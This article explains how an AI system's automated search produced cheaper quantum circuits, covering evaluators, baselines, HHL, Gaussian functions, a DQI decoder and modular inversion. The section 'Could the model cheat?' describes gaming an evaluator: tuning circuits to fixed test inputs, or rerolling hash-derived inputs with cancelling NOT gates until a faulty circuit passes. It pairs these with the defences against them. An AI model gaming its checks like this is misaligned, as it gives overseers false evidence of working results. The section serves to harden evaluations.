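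Whether such a gap matters depends on the larger algorithm. The gap is harmless if the algorithm meets the special case no more often than chance would suggest, but an algorithm that always began with that case would fail at its first step, however well the circuit does on average. Khattar and colleagues specify how to draw the inputs for each of their benchmarks because their bound holds only if the test inputs follow the same probabilities as the inputs in the actual algorithm. A tester can also add the known special cases by hand, though a new circuit design may have new ones.

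Errors can also come from the reference function, a classical program that is supposed to give the right answer. The evaluator compares each circuit with this program, so a mistake in it will make the evaluator reject correct circuits and accept ones that reproduce the mistake. Crichigno and Flammia found a fault of this kind in one of their contests at Phasecraft when they tried to reproduce a published table of results. The first version of their evaluator had left out parts of the physical system it was meant to describe. They fixed it before the contest began.

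The restriction on gates also excludes some useful quantum methods, including certain adders, that create superpositions and let them interfere inside the subroutine. In these circuits, one string of bits becomes many, up to 2ᵏ after k Hadamard gates. An evaluator that tracks a single string can't test such a circuit, so it has to reject it, even if the circuit is correct and uses fewer resources. The search can therefore find good designs only among those without internal interference. For parts of an algorithm that don't fit the restriction, Khattar and colleagues use formulas to calculate the resources needed, and they test only the rest.

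The evaluator also has to count every permitted gate that takes substantial work to perform. For example, a doubly controlled Z gate, which flips the sign when three qubits are all 1, takes as much work as a Toffoli gate, because adding a Hadamard gate before and after it on one of the qubits turns it into a Toffoli gate. If an evaluator allowed this gate but didn't count it, a search could lower its score by replacing Toffoli gates with it, without reducing the work the circuit takes.

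### Could the model cheat?

A search that rewards low scores will find any mistake in the rules that lowers them, whether or not the model intends to cheat. A circuit may leave out rare inputs if the task allows it, but it should not pass just because it happens to suit the test inputs. Crichigno and Flammia report that some approximate circuits in ecdsa.fail, a public contest to improve point-addition circuits, turned out to be tuned to the test inputs.

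A circuit that fails on 0.1% of inputs has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of passing 10,240 random tests. But if the evaluator always uses the same inputs, a search can adjust the circuit until it gets those right and ignore the others.

Khattar and colleagues prevent this by making the test inputs depend on the circuit. Their evaluator computes a hash of the circuit file, a kind of digital fingerprint, and uses it to generate the inputs. Changing even one byte of the file produces a completely new set. A participant could still keep adding pairs of NOT gates that cancel each other out, getting new inputs each time, until a faulty circuit passes. If each version has a 1 in 28,000 chance of passing, a computer might find one that does fairly quickly. So in a contest the organizers mix a secret number into the hash to keep participants from working out the inputs in advance. The very strict confidence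 standard also helps, since trying a few million versions doesn't help much when the chance of passing is 2⁻¹²⁸.

Crichigno and Flammia think sampling is too easy to exploit and insist on exact checks. For their circuits on up to eight qubits, this includes trying every one of the at most 256 possible bit strings. Before a contest starts, their evaluator has to reject a set of deliberately broken solutions and get a problem with a known answer right. They then freeze it and record its hash, and any later change invalidates all earlier scores. Submitted programs run without network access and can read the evaluator but not alter it. These are good precautions for any search of this kind, but the exact checks rely on the particular structure of the Phasecraft problems, and trying every input is impossible for a 256-bit point addition.

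The Claude team's main safeguard is keeping the evaluator separate from the model. This stops the model from grading its own work, but it doesn't rule out a loophole in the rules. As 林 points out, an "OK" in the team's published results means the circuit passed the team's own evaluator under that task's rules.

Now that the circuits are published and fixed, an outsider can run a better test, using 100,000 new inputs that neither Claude nor the team has seen. If a circuit was tuned to its original test inputs, its failure rate should rise clearly on the new ones. An outsider could also write a separate evaluator from the task description, which would expose mistakes in the original program. Rerunning the team's code on the team's inputs would show only that the published result is reproducible.

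### What the Lean proof adds

A circuit that passes every random test could still fail on a rare input. A mathematical proof can rule this out because it covers every input. The team has Lean proofs for part of the elliptic-curve work. According to 林, the proofs cover mathematical results on how to recover earlier choices in the divsteps method from the numbers still in the circuit, and the limit of 590 repetitions for the worst input.

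The first of these matters most for a new design. Claude's early recovery rules worked on small examples and then failed, so the final rule might also have had exceptions, which random tests could have missed. The Lean proof rules out exceptions to the rule itself.

The theorem doesn't show that the circuit follows the rule correctly. A misplaced gate or a temporary qubit left uncleared would make the circuit wrong even though the theorem is true. According to the documentation that 林 cites, the proofs do not cover the complete quantum circuit or its resource counts. The evidence for the circuit as a whole still comes from the random tests.

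The proof gives a limit of 590 steps, but the published circuit stops at 533, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the circuit is correct for every input. Extending the circuit to 590 steps would remove this cause of failure but require more Toffoli gates.

Lean checks that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem describes the right thing. To cover a whole circuit, the theorem would also have to describe every gate and the resources the circuit uses. The proofs in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* do this for complete quantum programs.

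## What did the search find on each of the eight tasks?

Gu and colleagues drew the eight tasks from numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. Press accounts and the team's public files give figures for four of them:

| Task | Where it is used | Toffoli gates and qubits | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation angle | HHL, an algorithm for linear equations | both lower than the baseline | about 32 times lower |
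| Fixed-point Gaussian function | quantum chemistry | both lower than the baseline | about 39 times lower |
| Decoder | DQI (Decoded Quantum Interferometry), an optimization algorithm | both lower than the baseline | about 12 times lower |
| Modular inversion, tested inside point addition | attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography | several designs, one with 4,006,673 gates and 935 qubits | no single factor |

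The three factors come from the press accounts, and the counts in the last row from the team's results file, as 林 reports it. Modular inversion is the only one of the eight tasks that did not end with both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than its baseline, so the other four tasks also improved on both counts. Anthropic claims gains of tenfold or more only "in some cases", so the factors of 12, 32 and 39 are probably not typical.

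If the qubit and Toffoli counts fell equally, a 32-fold drop in their product would make each about 5.7 times lower. An equal split may not be possible, because a circuit needs qubits to hold its input and its answer. For example, if each takes 20 bits, the circuit needs at least 40 qubits. A 200-qubit baseline could then shrink by a factor of 5 at most, so the Toffoli count would have to fall by a factor of at least 6.4.

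### Seven tasks or eight?

Accounts of the work differ on whether Claude improved seven circuits or all eight. In their abstract, Gu and colleagues report lower Toffoli and qubit counts in seven tasks and describe the eighth, modular inversion, separately. Crichigno and Flammia also give the result as seven of eight. Anthropic's post, which is less precise, mentions eight specifications and then states that Claude "found designs that improve on the best published circuits". The preprint supports a claim of fewer qubits and fewer gates for only seven circuits, but the post can easily be read as making that claim for all eight.

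The post's wording can still be defended for modular inversion, because a new design can be an improvement without using both fewer gates and fewer qubits than an existing one. The invented four-stage calculation from the first section had one design with 700 gates and 50 qubits and another with 900 gates and 40 qubits. A new design with 750 gates and 45 qubits would not beat either of them on both counts. But someone with a 45-qubit machine, which can't run the 700-gate design, could use the new design instead of the 900-gate one and save 150 gates. The preprint claims this kind of improvement for the eighth task.

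### The rotation angle in HHL

HHL, named after its inventors Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, is a quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations, Ax = b. The matrix A has certain directions, called eigenvectors, that it only stretches or shrinks, each by a factor called its eigenvalue, λ. To solve the equations, one splits b into parts along the eigenvectors and divides each part by that eigenvector's λ.

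HHL first writes the eigenvalues into a register, all in superposition. It then has to divide each amplitude by the matching λ, which no reversible gate can do directly. Instead, the algorithm rotates an extra qubit from |0⟩ to

√(1 − C²/λ²) |0⟩ + (C/λ) |1⟩,

where C is a constant no larger than the smallest eigenvalue. If a measurement of the extra qubit gives 1, the remaining amplitudes are the original ones divided by λ, up to a common scale. To perform the rotation, the circuit needs the angle arcsin(C/λ), and computing that angle is the task that Claude worked on.

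Suppose b has equal parts along two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1 and 2, and C is 1. The angles are then 90° and 30°, so the amplitudes of the extra qubit's |1⟩ state are 1 and 1/2. The measurement gives 1 with probability 5/8. After that result, the part along the first eigenvector is twice as large as the part along the second, as in the solution.

A quantum circuit can compute the angle with a division followed by an arcsine, but this is wasteful. One standard method for finding 1/λ starts with a rough guess y and repeatedly replaces it with y(2 − λy), which doubles the number of correct bits each time. Starting from three correct bits, three rounds give 24. Each round takes two multiplications, and a 20-bit multiplication takes about 400 Toffoli gates, so the division alone takes about 2,400. The arcsine adds more, and uncomputing the intermediate results roughly doubles the total.

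The rest of the algorithm uses only the angle, not 1/λ itself, so a designer can treat arcsin(C/λ) as one function, cut its range into short pieces, and store a simple formula for each piece in a table. Sharma and Lau do something similar in one of their reference circuits for financial contracts, where a single table replaces an exponential, a rescaling, a square root and an arcsine.

The HHL angle is awkward to tabulate because it changes unevenly. With C = 1, it falls from 90° at λ = 1 to 30° at λ = 2 and 5.7° at λ = 10, then slowly approaches zero. A table with pieces of equal width would need very narrow ones to follow the steep part, and would waste most of them on the flat part.

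Sharma and Lau used this same task to calibrate their own search, and their circuit gets around the problem by rescaling small inputs before looking up the formula's coefficients, then multiplying and later undoing the rescaling. It also reduces the cleanup work. The circuit measures one of the looked-up numbers early, which frees its qubits but leaves unwanted signs that depend on the original input. It keeps the measurement outcomes until it has restored that input, then cancels these signs together with those from the other looked-up numbers. This is a different circuit from the one behind the 32-fold figure, and the instructions for their best version included hand-written hints. Still, it suggests there was a lot to gain from redesigning the whole calculation instead of speeding up the division.

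HHL also shows why it matters which inputs a circuit gets wrong. Suppose the eigenvalues are the whole numbers from 1 to 65,535, and b has equal components along all the eigenvectors. Each component's weight in the solution is proportional to 1/λ², where λ is its eigenvalue, so the ten smallest eigenvalues carry 94% of the weight but make up only 0.015% of the possible inputs. An evaluator that drew eigenvalues uniformly and allowed 0.02% of the answers to be wrong could therefore accept a circuit that ruined nearly the whole solution. A failure allowance for this task would have to weight inputs by their importance to the solution, or allow no failures among small eigenvalues.

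### The Gaussian function

A Gaussian is the bell-shaped function e^(−x²), usually with constants that set its height and width. Chemists commonly describe the electrons in a molecule with sums of Gaussians, because they make many of the necessary integrals easy to compute. A quantum algorithm that holds an electron in a superposition of positions may have to evaluate the function at all of them at once. "Fixed-point" means that the circuit writes numbers with a fixed count of binary digits after the point, just as prices have two decimal places.

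Ordinary software usually computes an exponential by splitting it. To find e^(−y), it divides y by ln 2 and separates the result into a whole number k and a fraction f, so that

e^(−y) = 2^(−k) × 2^(−f).

On an ordinary processor, multiplying by 2^(−k) takes almost no time because it only shifts the binary digits k places, and a small table or short formula gives 2^(−f). The shift is harder in a quantum circuit because k may be in superposition, so the circuit has to include every possible shift and control each one. For a 20-bit number and shifts of up to 31 places, that takes about 100 controlled swaps, each of which needs a Toffoli gate. The circuit also has to compute x² first and uncompute it afterwards.

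Another approach is to tabulate the Gaussian directly. Suppose every answer has to be within one millionth of the true value. Beyond x = 4 the function is smaller than that, so the circuit can return zero, and by symmetry it only has to cover x from 0 to 4. The designer can fit a straight line to each piece of the curve, or a polynomial of higher degree, which needs fewer pieces but more multiplications. Looking up an entry takes about one Toffoli gate per table entry. With 20-bit multiplications at 400 gates each, a rough calculation gives:

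| Formula on each piece | Pieces needed | Gates for lookup | Gates for multiplication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1,400 | 1,400 | 400 | 1,800 |
| Quadratic | 110 | 110 | 800 | 910 |
| Cubic | 32 | 32 | 1,200 | 1,232 |

Here the quadratic needs about half as many gates as the straight line. The totals exclude cleanup and could be reduced further, for example by making the pieces wider where the curve is nearly flat. A different row might need the fewest gates at another precision or with a more efficient multiplication. This task suits an automated search because a program that generates circuits can try many of these combinations.

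The two largest factors in the results table are for numerical functions, perhaps because these functions can be off by a small amount on every input, whereas a decoder or a modular inversion has only one correct answer. The designer can therefore choose among many formulas that are accurate enough, and a baseline built for general use is unlikely to have the best one for a particular range and precision.

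### Looking up entries in a table

Gu and colleagues also name table lookup, or QROM (quantum read-only memory), as one of the basic routines that quantum algorithms rely on. The data are fixed in advance, but the address may be in superposition, so the circuit must be able to fetch every entry.

The plain method goes through the entries one at a time and copies out the one that matches the address. A faster method fetches k entries at once into separate blocks of qubits and then swaps the right one into place. For L entries of b bits each, this takes about

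L/k + b(k − 1)

Toffoli gates, and needs k blocks of b qubits. The following figures are for 4,096 entries of 16 bits, with 24 more qubits for the address and scratch space:

| Entries fetched at once | Toffoli gates | Qubits | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 40 | 163,840 |
| 4 | 1,072 | 88 | 94,336 |
| 16 | 496 | 280 | 138,880 |

Moving down the table always reduces the number of gates but adds qubits, so changing k can't reduce both counts. To do that, a designer has to use structure in the data or avoid part of the work. In one of Sharma and Lau's circuits, the table of payments has many addresses for which the contract has already ended. The circuit merges these into a few shared entries, and also merges addresses that are not expected to occur. Their HHL circuit combines the cleanup of two lookups, which reduced the number of gates used to clear looked-up values from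 4,562 to 453.

### How much depends on the baseline?

A factor of 32 or 39 could mean that the new circuit is very good or that the old one was poor. The preprint's abstract compares the circuits with "the state of the art", and Anthropic's post compares them with the best published designs. But a published design rarely matches a new task exactly. It may use a different number of bits, allow different errors, or leave out the cleanup. For a fair comparison, a team often has to adapt or rebuild the old design, and the result then depends on how well it does that.

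Sharma and Lau faced this problem because published estimates for pricing financial contracts count different operations and define accuracy differently. They therefore built their own reference circuits under the same rules as the new ones. For a contract with 26 payment dates, they had two:

| Design compared with the final circuit | Toffoli gates | Qubits | Final circuit's advantage in combined cost |
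|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the price on each date | 3,334,652 | 653 | about 966 times |
| Looks up the payment in a table | 28,428 | 384 | 4.84 times |

The final circuit uses 8,381 gates and 269 qubits in both rows. Most of the work in the first design is arithmetic that a table makes unnecessary, including an exponential at every date. The improvement over that design is nearly thousandfold, but Sharma and Lau chose 4.84 as their headline figure because someone familiar with table lookups would be unlikely to start from the first design.

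This example is relevant to the Gaussian, which is also an exponential. If the baseline for that task evaluates the function with general-purpose arithmetic, much of the 39-fold gain could come from switching to a table. The switch would still save resources for anyone using the old circuit, but it would be less impressive as a discovery because piecewise formulas and table lookups are well known.

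Even a recent published result can be a weak baseline. Crichigno and Flammia found two examples while preparing their contests at Phasecraft. One was in a contest to find the best way to arrange a simulation's interactions on a chip whose qubits connect only to their neighbours. Before any agent took part, a simple greedy rule beat the published reference on every problem they tried. They recorded this so that readers would not overrate later gains over it. On the largest problem, the agents eventually used 73% fewer swap operations than the reference.

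Their other example comes from the contest on encodings, where a published table gave 237 as the lowest cost of a standard encoding for a grid of nine sites. Crichigno and Flammia tried all 362,880 possible orderings and showed that the minimum is 201. On the largest grid, the agents' best encoding was 37% better than this standard encoding, 23% better than the best published value, and 11% better than the best standard encoding that Crichigno and Flammia scored with their own evaluator. The 11% figure is the fairest measure of what the agents added.

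The Toffoli and qubit counts of the new circuits don't depend on which old design they are compared with. A reader who knows a better old design than the one Gu and colleagues chose can compare its counts with the new ones and calculate a different improvement factor. Because the team published the circuits, that reader can also adjust the old design to the task's rules and run it through the same evaluator.

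### Precision can create a gain by itself

Precision is the first thing to match in such a comparison. In schoolbook multiplication, going from 32 bits to 16 cuts the gates to a quarter and the qubits to half, so the product of the two falls by a factor of eight without any new idea. If a baseline used a little over three times as many bits as the circuit compared with it, its product would be 32 times higher for that reason alone.

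Six settings that Sharma and Lau tried on their fixed template for a three-asset contract show that the effect is much weaker in circuits that do little multiplication. The settings combined 24, 26 or 28 bits after the binary point with a tight or loose fit of a table to the payoff curve. A circuit was allowed to be off by more than 0.00001 radians in at most one of 100,000 tests.

| Bits after the point | Fit of the table | Tests over the limit | Combined cost |
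|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | tight | 615 | rejected |
| 24 | loose | 976 | rejected |
| 26 | tight | 0 | 12,513,540 |
| 26 | loose | 0 | 11,635,140 |
| 28 | tight | 0 | 13,044,416 |
| 28 | loose | 0 | 12,156,144 |

Two unnecessary bits of precision raised the combined cost by only about 4%, while two bits too few made the circuit fail hundreds of times more often than the rules allowed. So if both circuits passed the same test, a small mismatch in precision would not have changed this comparison much. A baseline designed for a far stricter tolerance would have changed it more.

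Two tolerances can also be compared directly only if they limit the error in the same quantity. Sharma and Lau's limit of 0.00001 applies to an angle, while an earlier paper on the same contracts allowed an error of 0.0001 in the payoff. The new circuits are therefore not necessarily ten times more precise, even though their limit is ten times smaller. The same problem could arise for the HHL task if one designer limited the error in the angle and another limited the error in C/λ, because near 90° a tiny change in C/λ changes the angle a great deal.

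### New algorithm, better arithmetic or permitted errors?

A circuit's combined resource use can fall because it uses a different algorithm, does the same arithmetic with fewer gates, or gets some answers wrong. Modular inversion is the clearest case of a new algorithm among the eight tasks, because divsteps had not been practical in a reversible circuit before. The reasons for the reduction are harder to separate for the numerical functions, because the choice of formula, the number of bits and the permitted error depend on one another.

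Sharma and Lau published a count of gates by stage for each of their two main redesigns, and the two counts look very different.

For the contract on three assets, 96% of the total saving came from changing what the circuit stores. The reference design kept a running logarithm of each asset's price, with 26 bits after the binary point, and updated it on each of 20 dates. The new circuit instead keeps three running totals of the whole numbers that describe the market's random moves. To compare a price with a threshold, it temporarily computes a weighted combination of these totals. This change reduced the number of gates for tracking the prices from 14,160 to 5,292.

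The savings on the contract with 26 payment dates were spread across several parts of the circuit. Relative to the design that looks up payments, the circuit saved 5,312 gates in its additions, 5,267 in deciding when the contract ends, 4,109 in clearing looked-up values and 3,293 in computing the final angle. Several changes made it easier to decide when the contract ends. Each table entry now has an extra bit that records whether the price has reached the level that ends the contract, so the circuit no longer needs a separate comparison. The circuit also stores the payments so far minus the total that ends the contract, so the sign shows whether they have reached it.

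A further saving came from rewriting the payoff. The contract stops when the payments reach a total of 5, and the last payment is cut so that the total doesn't exceed that cap. Future payments are also worth slightly less than immediate ones. If E is the amount by which the last full payment would overshoot the cap, d is the discount factor on that date, and Y is the combined effect of discounting on all the full payments, then the discounted payoff is

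5 + Y + (1 − d)E.

Y never exceeds 10.8 in size, so the circuit can store this correction in a short register rather than a longer discounted total. The formula is exact, so any errors come from rounding its inputs.

Other savings in these circuits come from permitted errors. The weights in the three-asset contract should have a ratio of √3, but the circuit uses 7,150/4,128, which is too large by about 0.00002. It also skips one asset's threshold test on the first 11 dates, because that asset is unlikely to have fallen far enough by then. Skipping these tests saved little, since the gate count for all threshold tests together fell only from 1,000 to 884. The approximate weights probably helped more, but they are part of the new way of storing prices, so their savings can't be separated from the algorithm's.

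These shortcuts make the new circuit less accurate on difficult inputs. Sharma and Lau picked 900 difficult cases close to the contract's thresholds, and the reference circuit exceeded the error limit in 52 of them, while the new circuit exceeded it in 241. In ordinary use such cases are so rare that the new circuit should exceed the limit about 6 times in 100 million, far below the permitted 1 in 100,000. Both circuits therefore meet the same requirement, so comparing the resources they use is fair by that standard. However, a user who expected many difficult inputs would have reason to choose the old design even though it uses more resources.

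The same question arises for those of Claude's eight tasks that permit failures. If a baseline gives the right answer on every input and the new circuit fails as often as the task allows, part of the gain comes from the looser requirement. One could measure that part by removing the handling of the same rare cases from the baseline and counting its gates again. Permitting failures is unlikely to produce a 30-fold gain by itself, unless the baseline used nearly all its gates on inputs that rarely occur.

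## How did the decoder for a quantum optimization algorithm become about 12 times cheaper?

The decoder's savings came from both a different algorithm and permitted errors, which are fairly easy to tell apart here. Claude replaced the baseline's decoding method, reportedly reducing the Toffoli gates from about 5.1 million to about 440,000. It also allowed errors in cases that almost never occur by not reserving memory for them, and the circuit used slightly fewer qubits than the baseline.

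### From optimization to decoding

The decoder is part of Decoded Quantum Interferometry (DQI), which Jordan and colleagues introduced in *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2024). DQI takes a long list of constraints and looks for an assignment that satisfies as many as possible. *Decoded Quantum Interferometry Under Noise* (2025) explains that DQI uses a quantum Fourier transform to concentrate the amplitude on assignments that satisfy many constraints, so that a measurement is likely to return one.

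A small example shows where decoding comes in. It has two bits, x₁ and x₂, and three constraints: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, and x₁ = x₂. DQI starts with a superposition of "marks", three-bit strings that each select some of the constraints, in this case at most one. A mark gets a minus sign if its constraint requires a bit to be 1. The circuit then computes a two-bit syndrome that records which variables appear in the selected constraint.

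| Selected constraint | Mark | Sign | Syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 000 | + | 00 |
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | − | 10 |
| x₂ = 1 | 010 | − | 01 |
| x₁ = x₂ | 001 | + | 11 |

If the circuit now returns every mark to 000, the syndrome register is left in the state (|00⟩ − |10⟩ − |01⟩ + |11⟩)/2. After a Hadamard gate on each of its qubits, a measurement gives 11 with certainty, and 11 is the only assignment that satisfies all three constraints. If the marks stay, the four terms can't interfere, and a measurement gives each of the four assignments with probability 1/4, which is no better than guessing.

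To clear a mark, the circuit has to work out from the syndrome which mark produced it. A receiver faces the same problem with a damaged message, where a decoder uses the syndrome to infer which positions have errors. In DQI, the marks take the place of the errors. The decoder has to handle all the syndromes in superposition and be reversible, so that its temporary values don't spoil the interference either.

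In larger problems, a mark selects up to ℓ constraints, so the decoder has to correct up to ℓ errors. Correcting more errors leads to better solutions. If half of all possible values satisfy each of m constraints, DQI satisfies an expected fraction of

1/2 + √((ℓ/m)(1 − ℓ/m)).

A decoder that corrects errors in 5% of the positions gives about 72%, compared with 50% for a random assignment.

### Reed–Solomon codes

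The main test problem for DQI is optimal polynomial intersection (OPI). Each point has a set of allowed values, and the goal is to find a polynomial of limited degree that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. All arithmetic is in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the remainders modulo 7. The corresponding code is a Reed–Solomon code, a type also used in QR codes.

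A Reed–Solomon code stores a message as a polynomial and transmits the polynomial's values. Suppose the message is the line 2 + 3x modulo 7, and two of its six values arrive wrong:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Received | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The true line still matches four of the received values. Any other line meets the true one in at most one point, so it can match at most three received values, the one at that point and the two wrong ones. The receiver can therefore recover the line despite any two errors.

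Decoders find the errors without trying every line. They multiply each received value by x, add up the results modulo 7, and do the same with x², x³ and x⁴. For an undamaged line all four sums are 0, so the sums depend only on the errors. The sums are called syndromes, and here they are 2, 0, 2 and 3. When there are two errors, each syndrome from the third onwards is a fixed combination of the two before it. Finding that combination is the main step in decoding, because it reveals where the errors are.

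### Why Euclid's algorithm is awkward

The baseline finds the combination with the extended Euclidean algorithm. Euclid's algorithm finds a greatest common divisor by repeated division, and the extended version also keeps track of the multipliers. The decoder turns the syndromes into a polynomial, here 2 + 2x² + 3x³, and divides x⁴ by it. It then repeatedly divides the previous divisor by the latest remainder until the remainder has degree below 2. The example takes two divisions, with remainders 2x² + 4x + 2 and 5x + 6.

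With only one error, the algorithm would have finished after a single division. If the last syndrome had been 0, the first quotient would have been longer. The data therefore determine how many divisions are needed and how much work each one takes. A quantum circuit can't branch, so it needs enough steps for the slowest case, and it needs controlled shifts to line up polynomials of varying length.

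Making the decoder efficient is hard, and researchers had already put considerable work into it. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025) describes a synchronized version of Euclid's algorithm, developed at Google, that is probably the basis of Claude's baseline. For polynomials of degree n with b-bit coefficients, its main memory requirement is 2nb qubits. On the paper's smaller OPI instance, which has 70 coefficients of 12 bits, that is 1,680 of the 1,885 qubits used by the whole optimization algorithm.

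### Berlekamp–Massey on the same example

Claude chose the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm. It reads the syndromes one at a time and keeps a rule that predicts the next syndrome from the previous ones. Whenever the prediction is off, it repairs the rule. On the syndromes 2, 0, 2 and 3, it runs as follows, with all numbers modulo 7:

| Step | Predicted | Actual | Miss | Rule after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
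| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 × the previous syndrome |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | always 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | the syndrome two places back |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 × the previous syndrome + the one two places back |

The algorithm repairs a rule by adding a multiple of an earlier rule that failed. In step 4, the current rule misses by 3. The algorithm goes back to the rule "always 0", which missed by 2 in step 3, and delays it by one place so that its miss falls in step 4. It then adds 5 times the delayed rule, because 5 × 2 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. The prediction for step 3 stays correct because the term added there is 5 times the second syndrome, which is 0.

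The final rule corresponds to the equation z² = 5z + 1. Its solutions modulo 7 are 2 and 3, which are the points where the errors occurred. The first two syndromes then give the error sizes, 3 and 1. Subtracting these from the received values 4 and 5 restores the original 1 and 4.

Four syndromes take four steps, whatever their values. Each step computes a prediction, finds how far off it is, and adds a multiple of the older rule to the current one. Whether the current rule should replace the older one for use in later corrections still depends on the data, but a circuit can handle this with a controlled swap at a fixed place.

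The rule grows by about one term every two steps, so step k needs about k multiplications, half to find the miss and half for the repair. For 70 syndromes, that adds up to roughly 2,485 multiplications. A schoolbook multiplication of 12-bit field elements takes 144 Toffoli gates, so the total is about 360,000 gates before any cleanup, close to the reported 440,000. The two algorithms need comparable work on an ordinary computer, so most of the baseline's 5.1 million gates presumably go into managing steps of varying size.

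### What was new?

Berlekamp–Massey was a good choice by Claude, but it was already a known option for DQI. The algorithm dates from 1968 and 1969, and *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (2026) treats this kind of decoding as conventional. Jordan and colleagues' original DQI paper contains a reversible Berlekamp–Massey circuit, and Khattar, Shutty and colleagues mention the algorithm as an alternative to Euclid's, which they build on.

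Claude's own contribution was to build on that option. Antipov says the 12-fold reduction came only after further changes to the circuit, and the one he describes in detail is the memory saving. He applies the figure to the most resource-intensive part of the decoder, presumably the search for the rule, which both algorithms perform. Locating the errors from the finished rule is a separate step. The gate count fell by a factor of 11.6, and the circuit also used slightly fewer qubits, so the combined measure of gates and qubits fell by a factor of about 12.

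### The 403 million simulations

A reversible circuit has to be able to undo each step of Berlekamp–Massey. It can undo most steps without a special record, but when the calculation departs from its usual pattern, it has to store an extra value. A circuit that works for every input needs room for the worst case, in which this happens repeatedly, and that would take hundreds of qubits.

Antipov reports that Claude ran 403 million simulations to test how much of this room the decoder uses, and found that storing one exceptional value is almost always enough. The circuit reserves 19 qubits for that value and fails on the roughly 1 in 10,000 runs that need more.

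Claude needed the simulations to measure the failure rate accurately, and there were plenty of them. If the rate were one in 10,000, Claude would have seen about 40,000 failures, enough to measure it to within about 1%.

A rough calculation gives figures of about the same size. Suppose the decoder handles 70 syndromes in a field of 4,096 elements, as in the smaller Google instance, and the pattern breaks whenever a miss is 0. That would happen in about one step in seven in the example modulo 7, but in only about one in 4,096 in the larger field. The probability of two or more breaks in 70 steps is then about 1 in 7,000. The 19 qubits are also consistent with this model, since a field element takes 12 bits and the step number takes 7. Storing a 12-bit value for every step would take 840 qubits.

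The small reserve is probably why the circuit beat its baseline on both gates and qubits. On an instance of this size, the syndromes take 840 qubits and the two rules together take about as many, which already adds up to roughly the 1,680 that Euclid's algorithm needs. With several hundred more qubits, Claude's circuit would still have used far fewer gates than the baseline, but it would have needed more qubits.

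### Why one failure in 10,000 is acceptable

DQI runs the decoder only once before measuring the answer, so failures don't build up as they might over many point additions. Failures are also easy to notice. *Multivariate Decoded Quantum Interferometry for Weighted Optimization* (2026) analyses an imperfect decoder by dividing the possible errors into those it decodes and those it doesn't, and keeps only the runs in which the error register (the marks, in the small example) returns to zero. With Claude's decoder, this check would discard about one run in 10,000. In the remaining runs, the absence of the errors it can't decode changes the probability of any result by at most √0.0001, or 1 percentage point.

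Anyone can also check the final answer by counting how many constraints it satisfies. The smaller Google instance already needs about 17 runs on average to produce a good enough solution, so one extra run in every 10,000 makes no practical difference.

Someone who used the same decoder many times within a longer calculation, or who couldn't check the result, might need a much lower failure rate. They would not have to go back to hundreds of qubits. In the rough model above, each additional slot makes failures far rarer:

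| Exceptional values stored | Qubits reserved | Runs that need more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 59 |
| 1 | 19 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 2 | 38 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 3 | 57 | 1 in 300 million |

Handling the extra slots would also take some Toffoli gates, which the table leaves out. A guarantee for every input would still need the full reserve.

### How much of DQI is the decoder?

Khattar, Shutty and colleagues estimate that a complete run of DQI on the instance with 70 coefficients takes 5.72 million Toffoli gates, and they describe the reversible decoder as the dominant part. If Claude's baseline of 5.1 million gates refers to an instance of the same size, the decoder accounts for about 89% of the total.

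On that assumption, the new decoder would reduce a run from 5.72 million gates to about 1.06 million, a factor of 5.4. The 620,000 gates outside the decoder would then make up more than half of the total. Even a decoder that needed no gates would reduce the baseline gate count by a factor of only about 9, so the next large saving would have to come partly from elsewhere in the algorithm.

### Is DQI's advantage settled?

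The case for a quantum advantage on OPI rests on the failure of known classical methods. The simplest of these, Prange's algorithm, picks as many points as the polynomial has coefficients, chooses an allowed value at each, and fits the polynomial exactly. At the remaining points, the polynomial takes allowed values only by chance. With ten points per coefficient and half of all values allowed, this satisfies 55% of the constraints on average, while DQI satisfies 72%. A classical computer can try other choices in search of a better result, but Khattar, Shutty and colleagues estimate that their instances would take more than 10²³ trials.

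That estimate assumes that nobody finds a better attack. The same team had moved the problem to fields with 2ᵇ elements, where the arithmetic takes fewer gates but an attacker has more structure to exploit. They therefore had to devise a stronger version of Prange's algorithm, and then looked for instances that resist it. A much better classical algorithm for OPI would remove the main reason to build this decoder, however few gates it needs.

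*A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* now proves an advantage, but in a more restricted setting. There, an algorithm learns which values are allowed by querying an oracle, a black box that answers whether a given value belongs to a set. DQI needs at most one query per set. When the sets are written out explicitly, a classical algorithm can look for patterns in them, so a bound on queries doesn't prove an advantage in that case.

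The results are less favourable for other problems. *Weighted performance bounds for decoded quantum interferometry with imperfect decoding* (2026) cites a paper by Parekh whose title reports no quantum advantage for MaxCut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In November 2026, researchers at JPMorgan Chase released *No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders* (2026). GPT-6 Sol first pointed out one of the key mathematical connections in that paper. A local decoder determines each position using a limited neighbourhood of constraints. Reed–Solomon decoding isn't local, because every syndrome depends on all the points, so the result should not apply to OPI.

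## How did Claude make the divsteps inversion method reversible?

The DQI decoder could reserve room for a single exceptional value because its calculation rarely left the usual pattern. Modular inversion can't use that shortcut because it chooses between different operations at each of several hundred steps, and a reversible circuit must be able to retrace all of those choices. Earlier circuits kept a record of them. Claude's circuit instead recomputes some of them from numbers it still holds, which makes divsteps practical on a quantum computer.

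### Why inversion dominates point addition

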